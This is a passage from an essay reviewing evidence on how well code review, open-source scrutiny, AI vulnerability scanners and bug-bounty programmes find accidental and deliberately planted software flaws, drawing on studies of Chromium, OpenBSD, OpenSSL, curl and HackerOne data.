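Meetings can help if discussion leads reviewers to notice defects they missed alone. In the Lucent experiment, about 30% of the defects first came up at the meeting. Porter and colleagues cite lower figures from other researchers, about 25% from one author and 5% from a study of 50 design inspections. They also cite a controlled experiment with graduate students in which the gains were similarly low and were offset by defects that somebody had found alone but never reported at the meeting. Even the 30% can't be credited to discussion with confidence, because the reviewers might have found the same defects by spending the extra hours reading.

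Psychologists have studied why groups often produce fewer ideas than the same people working separately. Boodoo and colleagues list three causes from that research: only one person can talk at a time, people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and some leave the work to others.

Meetings also filter out false alarms. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues reviewers noted while reading alone were real defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style and ease of maintenance. The meetings removed 26% of the issues, but real defects still made up only 18% of what was left. The meetings therefore did not filter very well, and such filtering is riskier for a project worried about sabotage. A reviewer who has noticed something subtle may forget at the meeting why it looked wrong, or be talked out of it by colleagues who saw nothing. The one-flag rule would be safer here,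 with reviewers recording their findings separately and someone investigating each one before the group can dismiss it.

Groups of AI reviewers present a similar tradeoff. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes a system in which several AI reviewers comment on the same code and another merges their comments. Three reviewers caught more of the important bugs than one did, but also raised more false alarms. The larger group performed much better overall once the developers added a step to check the comments.

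### From ordinary flaws to planted ones

None of these reviewers faced an author who wanted the flaw to go undetected, and several features of the experiments probably make review look more effective than it would be against a hidden adversary.

The choice of flaw matters most. Braz and colleagues used well-known kinds of vulnerability, partly because reviewers should be able to recognise them. Even so, the share of participants who found a flaw without prompting ranged from 65% to 3%. An adversary who knew these rates would choose the flaw that only 3% found, or could choose a more obscure one.

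The code was also short and complete. Participants had everything they needed to recognise the flaws on the screen, whereas a reviewer of a real change may have to know how it interacts with code elsewhere. The participants were probably more diligent than average. They knew they were in a study, and in 2022 the researchers asked them to take the review as seriously as possible. Of the 522 people who opened that experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 15, including people who had left no comments. In a real project, the approval of a reviewer who skims the code counts as much as anyone else's. Participants also had no history with the author that might have made them less careful.

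Other features make the results too pessimistic. The researchers wrote new code so that nobody would have an advantage, but maintainers often know their own project well and may notice that a change is odd before they can say why it is dangerous. They can also ask the author to explain it, which the participants couldn't do. Most participants were general software developers, and they had little at stake beyond a five-dollar donation to charity. Before the 2022 experiment, the researchers showed the code to two security engineers, who each found both vulnerabilities. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their success suggests that one specialist would have been as effective as several of the ordinary participants.

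The Lucent experiment avoids many of these problems because professionals inspected code their company needed. But they were looking for ordinary defects, and an adversary has more reason than an honest colleague to make a change look unremarkable.

For planted flaws, the features that make the results too optimistic probably matter more than those that make them too pessimistic. A project can correct most of the latter by choosing reviewers who know the code, adding a specialist and telling everyone to look for security problems. But it can't stop an adversary from studying those arrangements and choosing a flaw the reviewers are likely to miss. Even after an explicit warning and a second look, 45 of 66 participants missed the unchecked number, which was in plain view in 145 lines of code.

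## How long do accidental flaws survive in widely used open-source code?

Participants in the review experiments looked at a few hundred lines of code at most, once or twice. Open-source programs stay public for years, so people have many more chances to notice a flaw. The records of large open-source projects show how often they do and how long it takes. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained or how many people read it.

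### Do files that more people handle have fewer flaws?

If many eyes made vulnerabilities shallow, files that more people work on should presumably have fewer of them. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested this on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) in a version that the company Red Hat distributed. They counted the developers who had changed each file before release and checked which files later needed a security repair. The association went in the opposite direction. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as the rest, a result that Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2014) cite in *How many eyeballs does a bug need?*

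*Strengthening the empirical analysis* (Meneely and Williams, 2010) repeated the analysis on PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a tool that records network traffic. In both projects and in the Linux kernel, vulnerable files had more developers on average than other files. The averages for the Linux kernel were 5.0 and 2.2.

This doesn't show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities, because busy, complex files tend to have both more developers and more flaws. Vulnerable files in the Linux kernel had gone through about 14 changes on average, compared with four for other files, and every change can introduce a mistake. The developers counted were also writing code, and may have done little reviewing.

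Files were also more likely to be vulnerable if they were shared by groups of developers who otherwise had little to do with one another. Independence is still useful for people who check code, but people whose changes have to fit together need to talk.

*An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) addressed the question more directly by counting reviewers. It covered 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 changes and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers adjusted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

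Controlling for file size addresses only one confounder. A project may also assign more reviewers to a file because a mistake there would be dangerous, and outside researchers may search that file for the same reason.

A more basic problem is that all these studies count known vulnerabilities. If extra reviewers and readers are good at finding flaws, the files they look at will have more known flaws and fewer hidden ones. A positive association between the number of people and known vulnerabilities is therefore about what one would expect whether or not extra people help, so I would put little weight on it as evidence for either view. The result about experience is more informative. Projects presumably send their most security-minded reviewers to the riskiest files, which should make experience look less helpful than it is, but the association was still favorable.

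### Evidence in favour of more eyes

Some field studies support the many-eyes hypothesis. *A security perspective on code review* also examines Chromium, but compares 114 security issues raised in reviews with 71 that reviewers missed. It reports initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at finding security issues. This comparison is better than a count of known flaws per file because it looks at the reviews themselves. However, the sample is small, and some of the association could run the other way, since people may join a review after someone raises a security concern. Only 1% of the reviewers' comments addressed security.

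Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisations, and found that bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes to the popular ones. An organisation probably has similar coding standards for all its projects, so the most likely explanation is Raymond's original claim about debugging, that a larger crowd of users finds more of the bugs. The comparison is reasonable evidence for that claim.

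*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) examined 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak association between the two. The files with the highest density of bugs were not the files with the highest density of vulnerabilities. A crowd that is good at finding crashes may therefore be looking in the wrong places for security flaws.

Two studies of ordinary software quality had mixed results. In *Does adding manpower also affect quality?* (2011), Meneely, Rotella and Williams followed a large Cisco networking product for five years. Larger teams and steady growth tended to precede better quality, while accelerating growth tended to precede worse quality. Datta and colleagues studied 1,016 bugs in Android. Developers whose bugs resembled those of many colleagues resolved them faster, but developers who linked otherwise separate colleagues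 seemed slower. The estimated slowdown is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could easily be noise.

Another way to test the claim is to compare open programs with closed ones. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages and found no significant difference between open and closed programs in how their vulnerabilities became known over time. Apache 2 and Microsoft's competing web server, both released in early 2000, had 80 and 83 published vulnerabilities by the end of his data. Schryen warned against using such counts to rank programs by security, since they depend on how attractive each program is to the people searching. Still, if public code gave defenders a very large advantage, it is a little surprising that the study found no significant difference.

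### Years, not days

Vulnerability lifetimes avoid some of these problems. Researchers take each flaw that somebody eventually found and ask how long it had been there.

OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, ought to be a favourable case for finding flaws quickly. Its developers had already audited the code extensively and repaired numerous vulnerabilities before the period studied in *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006). *Milk or Wine* traced the vulnerabilities reported in the seven and a half years after version 2.3 was released in May 1998. Of these 140 vulnerabilities, 87 had already been present in version 2.3. It took at least 2.6 years after the release for half of those 87 to be reported.

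The true median is probably longer, because the calculation counts time from the release of version 2.3, even though some of the code was older, and leaves out flaws that were still undiscovered in 2005.

Old code does seem to improve under scrutiny, but slowly. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Based on this decline, a statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of the flaws in version 2.3, which would leave about 42. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and also concluded that the system had become more secure with age.

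Schryen wrote that a median of 2.6 years seems to refute Raymond. I think that overstates the case against Raymond's slogan, which includes no time limit. The median does count against his confidence that a back door in Apache would last less than four days, at least for any back door that looks like an ordinary mistake.

The largest study of lifetimes is *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), in which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. They estimated when each flaw was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when developers had last changed the lines of code involved in its repair. The estimate for any single flaw can easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors mostly cancel out over a large group. For 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced by hand, the method overestimated the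 average lifetime by only 117 days.

The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was just under three. Projects differed a great deal.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | operating system core | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Apache httpd | web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
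| OpenSSL | encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | network analysis tool | 8.7 | 8.9 |

This table is not a reliable ranking of how well each project's reviewers do, because a young project can't have old flaws and a project that rewrites its code often will remove some flaws by accident. Chromium is younger than most of the others, and a wealthy company backs it. The table doesn't show how much each of these factors matters.

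Other studies date flaws differently and get different numbers, but nearly all are in years. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) gives an average of 883 or 1,350 days for the same 549 Android vulnerabilities, depending on which of the repaired lines is used to date the flaw. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) puts the typical time to detection at about four years. That is probably an overestimate, because GitHub assumed that a flaw was present in every earlier version listed as affected. At the low end, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of 3,663 vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year.

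These figures matter for planted flaws because an adversary may not need much time. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. On their fitted curve, about 94% of flaws are still in the code three months after they enter it, and 78% after a year. All of these flaws were eventually found, and nobody had tried to hide them.

### Heartbleed and curl

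Heartbleed, the flaw that did most to discredit the many-eyes hypothesis, was not especially old. It was in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The message included its own length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

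The programmer who wrote the code and the colleague who reviewed it both missed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that became famous because of how much damage it could do. It went out to users in March 2012, and the public learned of it in April 2014, after a Google engineer and a Finnish security company had found it separately. Two years is short for OpenSSL, where the average flaw lasted about seven.

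Jim Zemlin, the executive director of the Linux Foundation, said of the major open-source flaws of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". OpenSSL's later history supports him. The project gained money, developers and attention, and by the end of 2016 its monthly rate of changes had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL is unlikely to have suddenly become worse, so many of these flaws had probably been there for years without anyone searching for them properly.

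Daniel Stenberg, who founded the file-transfer program curl, examined the project's vulnerabilities in *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*. The project had logged 30 vulnerabilities in 16 years. On average, they had been in the code for 2,100 days when fixed, which is more than five and a half years, or about 30 releases.

Stenberg considered whether these flaws were unusually tricky and decided they weren't. He thought every one was fairly obvious once someone had spotted it, but hindsight makes flaws look easier than they were, so the probability of detecting them could still have been low. He also thought people had generally found them by running into a problem and looking for its cause, rather than by reading the code. He based this on how people had reported the flaws and had not asked them. Still, his account fits Raymond's original picture of users who stumble on bugs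 much better than that of a crowd studying the source code.

This is worrying for planted flaws, because a competent adversary would try to make sure that theirs caused no visible trouble.

### What lifetimes leave out

A flaw's lifetime can be measured only if somebody finds the flaw, which can make a poor record look good. Suppose two projects have 100 flaws each. Reviewers of the first find 50 within a year and never find the rest, while reviewers of the second find all 100 at a steady rate over ten years. The median lifetime of the flaws found is under a year in the first project and about five years in the second, but the first still has 50 flaws.

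The average age of flaws at repair can also rise while code is getting safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it rose by about 43 days per year in their data, and they considered two explanations. The first was that developers were introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, which would mean the code was getting safer. The second was that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, and flaws were getting older because the code was. They favoured the second because the distribution of ages stayed exponential, whereas under the first its shape should gradually change.

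The exponential shape also means that a flaw's chance of discovery in the coming year, about 22%, doesn't depend on how long the flaw has already survived. This is surprising if some flaws are much harder to find than others, as they were in the experiments, because people should find the easy ones first. One possible explanation is that the hardest flaws are missing from the data because nobody had found them by 2020.

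If so, lifetimes are least useful for the flaws that a hidden adversary would want to imitate. Learning about those flaws would require a new kind of reviewer who could search old code and find what everyone else had missed.

### The AI-found flaws of 2026

In 2026, AI systems became good enough to find vulnerabilities in large programs with little help, and people used them to search code that had been public for decades. The results are a natural experiment on human review, because earlier readers had either missed each flaw the systems found or kept it to themselves.

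Some of the flaws were very old:

- In October 2026, an autonomous system called Cipher found four vulnerabilities in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific instruments. They were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, so the oldest dated from about 1995. Cipher took three hours and 49 minutes, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*.
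- On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a critical flaw from April 2008 in EDK II, the open-source project underlying the firmware of most servers (the software that starts the machine before its operating system loads). An attacker on the network could take over a server while it was starting up. An unreleased Anthropic model had found it, and Google's AI found it independently, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*.
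- In June, the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found six vulnerabilities in curl, including the oldest that anyone had ever reported there.

Stenberg's earlier figures provide a baseline for curl. People had logged 30 vulnerabilities in the project's first 16 years. In 2026, after a wave of reports, a single release came with 18. The comparison is inexact because curl had grown and some of the 18 may have been recent mistakes, but it suggests that many flaws had remained for a better search to find.

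Curl also shows that a review by one capable AI can leave flaws for another to find. In May, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. AISLE's six followed in June. Either Mythos had missed them or nobody had used it to examine the relevant code thoroughly. AISLE sells its analyser and was keen to draw the comparison, so I wouldn't conclude much about which system is better.

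The most serious case was a flaw in PHP, which runs nearly 70% of websites. An OpenAI model found it in October, and *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranked the find among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that details leaked while researchers were still working to patch the flaw, and that attempted attacks surged. Finding a flaw protects users only if they get the repair before attackers exploit it, and a public repair can show attackers where to look.

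### How much did the AI systems really find?

Raw counts of AI findings exaggerate what human readers had missed. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft ran AI tools on six open-source projects. The tools produced thousands of raw findings. The companies cut these down to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to the maintainers. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty became a report.

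Some of the others could have been duplicates, or real bugs too minor to report, rather than false alarms. Still, somebody had to sort through them, and a project that received the raw list might well have given up. The 99 reports are the better measure of what people had missed, and an average of 16 or 17 per project is still a lot.

Checking reports and fixing flaws have become the slow part. In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner for maintainers that uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends a proposed fix with each report (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle to keep up with AI-found bugs (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*). Both measures help only if maintainers, many of them volunteers, have time to deal with the reports.

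### Did people look and miss, or did nobody look?

One can read this evidence as a failure of many eyes, since thousands of people had access to the code and it took a machine to find the flaws. It is also possible that hardly anybody had ever looked closely, so the hypothesis never got a fair test. In that case, a project could expect good results from paying a few more people to read its code carefully. If people did look and missed the flaws, adding more reviewers like them won't help much.

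The age of a flaw doesn't show how many people reviewed the code or how likely each was to notice the flaw. If ten people read the code carefully and each has a 20% chance of noticing the flaw, all of them will miss it about 11% of the time. The same is true if 110 people read it and each has a 2% chance. To tell these situations apart, we need to know how many people read the code and what they were looking for. As Ozment and Schechter pointed out, vulnerability reports don't include how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were.

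The AI discoveries don't settle this on their own either. The AI systems may have been better than people at recognising flaws, but they also made it easy to give a lot of attention to code that people found tedious.

There is decent evidence that a lack of attention explains much of the record. OpenSSL's developers found many more vulnerabilities once the project had money and people. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. One would expect this if effort were the limit, but also if a rise in reports drew in more people to deal with them.

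The results on types of flaw support the same conclusion. Within individual projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types. If flaws survived mainly because people couldn't recognise them, the types that are harder to recognise should have lasted longer. The study used only six broad categories, so there could still be large differences within each one.

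PHP and EPICS look like cases of too few readers. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) notes that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. EPICS has a specialised group of users, and a security executive quoted by The IT Nerd says they may leave an installation unchanged for years because upgrading means stopping experiments. Another executive said of such flaws that "if you haven't seen them in your systems, you haven't looked". Both executives work for companies that sell security services, but their account seems plausible for EPICS.

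EDK II is harder to explain that way. Maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and other projects had tested it with fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks. People with the right skills had looked for this kind of problem, but the flaw still survived for 18 years. Similarly, at least 87 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD survived an extensive audit by developers who cared about security more than most.

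Chromium falls in between. The project requires reviews, so somebody probably looked at most of the changes that introduced its 667 vulnerabilities. But only 1% of comments were about security, so many of those reviewers may have been thinking about something else. Like the participants in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, they might have found more flaws if somebody had asked them to look for security problems.

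I suspect that most of the old flaws survived because few people had read the code with security in mind, and that a minority, like the one in EDK II, survived careful review. This is fairly encouraging for accidental flaws, because a project can pay for more review from people or AI systems. It is less encouraging for planted flaws, since an adversary would try to produce the kind that survives an audit.

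A direct test would mix some of the files in which AI systems found old flaws with files whose flaws people had found quickly, and give them to experienced reviewers without saying where the flaws are. If reviewers did about equally well on both, the old flaws had survived mostly because too few people had read the code. If they did much worse on the old flaws, even when told to look for vulnerabilities, more reviewers of the same kind would have made little difference.

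## What do bug bounties show about adding outside searchers?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. One likely reason flaws last for years in public code is that people are free to read it but have little reason to, and a bounty gives them a reason. The organisation offering it lists the systems that outsiders may test and the rewards. People then search, mostly part-time and on their own, and report what they find. The organisation checks each report and normally pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Many organisations run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which handles the reports and payments.

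Bug bounty programmes record who reported each flaw, when, and how much they were paid, whereas open-source maintainers rarely know who has read their code. Researchers can therefore use bounty records to see how the number of flaws found changes as more people join, and how quickly each person's rate of finding them falls.

### New searchers or longer searches?

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, from the platform's launch in December 2013 to early 2016, to test a theory by Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball. They had argued that each tester brings different skills and habits, and so puts software under conditions in which different bugs appear. Raymond had explained the success of Linux in much the same way.

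Across bug bounty programmes, the number of rewarded flaws rose in proportion to the number of searchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. Taken at face value, this is better than the diminishing returns expected of independent reviewers.

The figure shows that successful searchers found no fewer flaws each in large programmes than in small ones. This is mild evidence against overcrowding, because people competing for the same few flaws would have had fewer paid finds each. But the figure doesn't show what would happen if a particular programme recruited more people, because programmes with more flaws or better pay presumably attract more searchers. The data also come from reward payments, so they appear to leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has at least one find, the number of finds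 is bound to rise roughly in proportion to the number of people.

Individual searchers ran out of finds quickly. Within one programme, a searcher's tenth find was about a seventieth as common as a first (the frequency of the kth find fell as k^−1.85). Later finds paid better, but not enough to offset their rarity. A searcher's total reward grew as k^1.40, so ten finds paid about 25 times as much as one, and they would have had to pay about 70 times as much to cancel the decline. Maillart and colleagues multiplied frequency by total reward and estimated that the expected payoff falls as k^−0.45, so it is about a third as large at the tenth find as at the first.

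They compared this to the St Petersburg game, a puzzle in which a player's possible winnings double with each coin toss while the chance of reaching them halves. In a bounty programme, the chance falls faster than the winnings rise, and every attempt takes time. A manager could raise the later rewards more steeply, but that would make the programme expensive, and the money would not help a searcher who had run out of ideas.

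Searchers can do better by moving between programmes. Across all 35 programmes combined, a tenth find was about an eleventh as common as a first, but the expected payoff rose slightly with each find. Searchers seem to have responded to this incentive. In the simplest version of the analysis, each newly launched programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month at every existing one. Older programmes lost fewer reports than young ones, possibly because they had fewer left to lose, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most.

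A programme's weekly finds typically peaked within weeks of launch, then declined as t^−0.4, to about 40% of their initial level by the tenth week and 16% by the hundredth. On that curve, doubling the time a programme has been open raises its total finds by only about 50%, whereas doubling the number of searchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many finds. Some programmes did not follow the curve. Twitter's finds, for example, arrived at an almost constant rate.

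Maillart and colleagues concluded that programmes should focus on recruiting people who have never looked at the software rather than keeping those who have already done well. They were sceptical of Uber's plan to use its 2016 bounty partly to find searchers to hire. They thought that a permanent team drawn from the crowd can't replace it, because searchers complement one another, and that people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest. They also advised programmes to draw attention to major code changes, which give earlier searchers something new to examine.

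The rapid decline may also reflect differences in skill among searchers. If most people can find one flaw in a given program and a few can find dozens, tenth finds would be rare even if nobody's chances of finding another flaw got worse. Some searchers may also have left for a new programme that paid better while they still had plenty of ideas for the old one. Newcomers are valuable under any of these explanations, but if differences in skill explain most of the decline, keeping the best searchers matters more than Maillart and colleagues suggest.

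### Who makes the finds, and what money buys

Searchers do seem to differ a great deal in skill. According to figures cited in *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), the top 7% of searchers on HackerOne account for nearly 40% of valid reports. On average, each of them makes about nine times as many as each of the other searchers. But a company that kept only the top 7% would still lose about 60% of its valid reports. It is harder to say how much security it would lose, because a count of reports doesn't distinguish trivial flaws from disastrous ones.

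Sridhar and Ng had access to HackerOne's data, including data from private, invitation-only programmes, because Ng worked there. Their sample covered more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated that a 10% increase in the average bounty brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports, which implies that doubling it would bring in roughly 7% to 15% more. They suggest that many searchers care more about experience and reputation than about money, or want to help.

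This is probably an underestimate, as they acknowledge, because they had no measure of how serious each flaw was. It may also hide a difference between beginners and the best searchers. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners hardly respond to pay, while the best searchers, who have other offers, respond more. If so, a higher bounty could attract the few people able to find a subtle flaw even if it had little effect on the total number of reports.

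Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and colleagues had earlier studied public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. They found that programmes with higher rewards received more reports, and that many programmes received fewer as time went on. Sridhar and Ng confirmed the decline. They estimated that, other things being equal, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. This is a big drop, because the median programme received only four.

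Unlike Maillart and colleagues, they found no significant effect of competition from new programmes on existing ones. They suggested that the earlier result could be biased because companies may open programmes when they see existing ones doing well. But that bias would make new programmes look less harmful to existing ones, so correcting it should strengthen the earlier result. Their own correction raised the estimated loss from 0.04 to 0.07 reports a month for each new programme, but made the estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By then HackerOne had many more programmes and searchers than in 2014, so one more programme would be expected to matter less.

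Opening a programme to everyone also brings more false alarms. Public programmes engage about 3.5 times as many searchers as private ones, but receive around ten times as many invalid reports. Sridhar and Ng also cite an analysis in which the average public programme cost $85,000 a year and found 156 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure excludes the platform's subscription fee and the staff time spent sorting through reports.

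### Do outsiders find different flaws?

Outside searchers are most useful if they find what an organisation's own staff would have missed. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Chromium, using security reports from 2008 to early 2021. For versions released to the general public, outsiders made 3,462 reports, Google's staff made 2,224, and its automated tools made 2,125. These totals are probably too high, because the researchers counted reports as valid even when Google had closed them without a fix.

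Outsiders and staff tended to report different kinds of flaws. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, made up 43% of staff reports and 22% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface, and their reports were less severe on average. The difference resembles the one between checkers and testers in the railway signalling experiment, but it could reflect where people chose to look rather than what they were able to recognise. If so, Google could have got some of the same benefit by telling its staff to look elsewhere.

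Sivagnanam and colleagues also identified 170 flaws that attackers had exploited and compared them with the other flaws outsiders had reported. The two sets were about equally severe but differed in the parts of the browser they affected and in the type of weakness. The evidence on type is thin because only 31 of the 170 exploited flaws had a recorded type. Still, if bounty hunters and attackers concentrate on different flaws, the number of flaws a programme finds is a poor guide to how many dangerous ones it has removed.

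### What repeated finds reveal

Rediscovery, in which people working separately find the same flaw, can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one person finds 50 flaws in a program, and a second person, searching independently, finds five of those 50. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the second person has probably found about 10% of all the flaws in the program, and most are still undiscovered. If the second person had found 45 of the 50, a third would have few left to find.

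This reasoning is too optimistic when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, split into easy and hard halves as in the earlier example (detection probabilities of 50% and 2%). Two reviewers would find about 26 flaws each, with 12 or 13 in common. That overlap gives an estimate of about 54 flaws in total, which leaves out nearly all of the hard ones. The estimate can also be too high, because two specialists with different interests may cover most of the program between them while rarely finding the same flaws.

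In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected the most detailed figures. They counted how often a second party reported the same vulnerability before the developers released a fix. They included medium-severity flaws for OpenSSL, but only more serious ones for the other software.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Share that a second party also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
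| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revised version. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that many of the duplicates they first counted for Chrome came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates, and the project's records don't even show that two parties found Heartbleed.

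A rate of 12.7% means that most finds are new, which at first seems to favor adding searchers. It also suggests that many flaws remain. Sivagnanam and colleagues found a similar rate for Chromium, about 10%.

Some flaws also seem to be much easier to find than others. If every serious flaw in Chrome had been equally easy to find again, only about 6% of the rediscovered ones should have had three or more finders. Herr and colleagues put the actual share at about 20%. For Android, the figures are about 12% expected and 30% actual. Varying difficulty is the obvious explanation, and it means that a handful of easy flaws account for much of the overlap between finders. Some of the gap could also be due to flaws that took longer to repair and so had more time to attract reports.

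### Why secret flaws have a lower rate

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, gave a much lower figure. It used data on more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) that a private group had collected over 14 years and kept for use. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, they found and disclosed 40%.

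The gap is widest over short periods. By three months after the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws in the data that Herr and colleagues used. There are several reasons for the difference:

- The private group wanted vulnerabilities that it could use in an attack, while people report all sorts of flaws to a developer. Its members may also have searched differently. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing and manual analysis tend to turn up different vulnerabilities.
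- Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its developer. RAND counted only cases in which outsiders publicly disclosed something the group already had. If another government had found the same vulnerability and kept quiet, it would not appear in RAND's figures.
- A flaw reported to its developer usually has a short life, so any second report has to come quickly. Nobody repairs a secret flaw until somebody else finds it, and repeats can therefore accumulate for years.
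- RAND's sample was small and mostly involved closed-source software, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects that attracted many searchers.

The rates measure different things. The higher ones apply when many people look for flaws they can report. RAND's are closer to the case of a hidden adversary, who wants a useful flaw that nobody else will notice. The comparison isn't exact, because the group found its vulnerabilities rather than planting them. But those vulnerabilities lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, which suggests that a capable attacker can keep a flaw for years even while many others search.

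Ablon and Bogart pointed out that overlap may be low because vulnerabilities are so plentiful that two groups seldom find the same one, or because they are so hard to find that few people find any given one. If they are plentiful, extra searchers will keep finding flaws for years without making an attacker's job much harder, because there is always another one to use. If they are hard to find, adding more searchers like the existing ones will help only slowly.

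It is also unclear how independent the repeated finds are. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Repairs explain part of this, since a published repair ends the count. But Sivagnanam and colleagues found that the chance of a repeat also fell with time among flaws whose repair had not yet reached users. People may find the easy flaws again quickly, leaving the hard ones. Something like a new testing tool or another searcher's success may also send several people to the same place at once. In an example from Herr and colleagues, anyone following two well-known researchers in 2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look.

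### When searchers share an AI tool

By 2026 many searchers were using AI tools, and the number of reports had become a problem. The curl project and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, each shut down or restricted their programmes for this reason, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

The best evidence on duplicates, where different people report the same bug, comes from the Linux kernel's security mailing list, which isn't a bounty programme. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to perhaps ten a week, with worthless AI-written reports making up the difference, and then in 2026 to between five and ten a day. By then most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.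 The team was also seeing duplicates every day, which was new.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, also wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). In May, Torvalds complained of enormous duplication because people were finding the same things with the same tools (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same bug found with AI to the security team on the same day.

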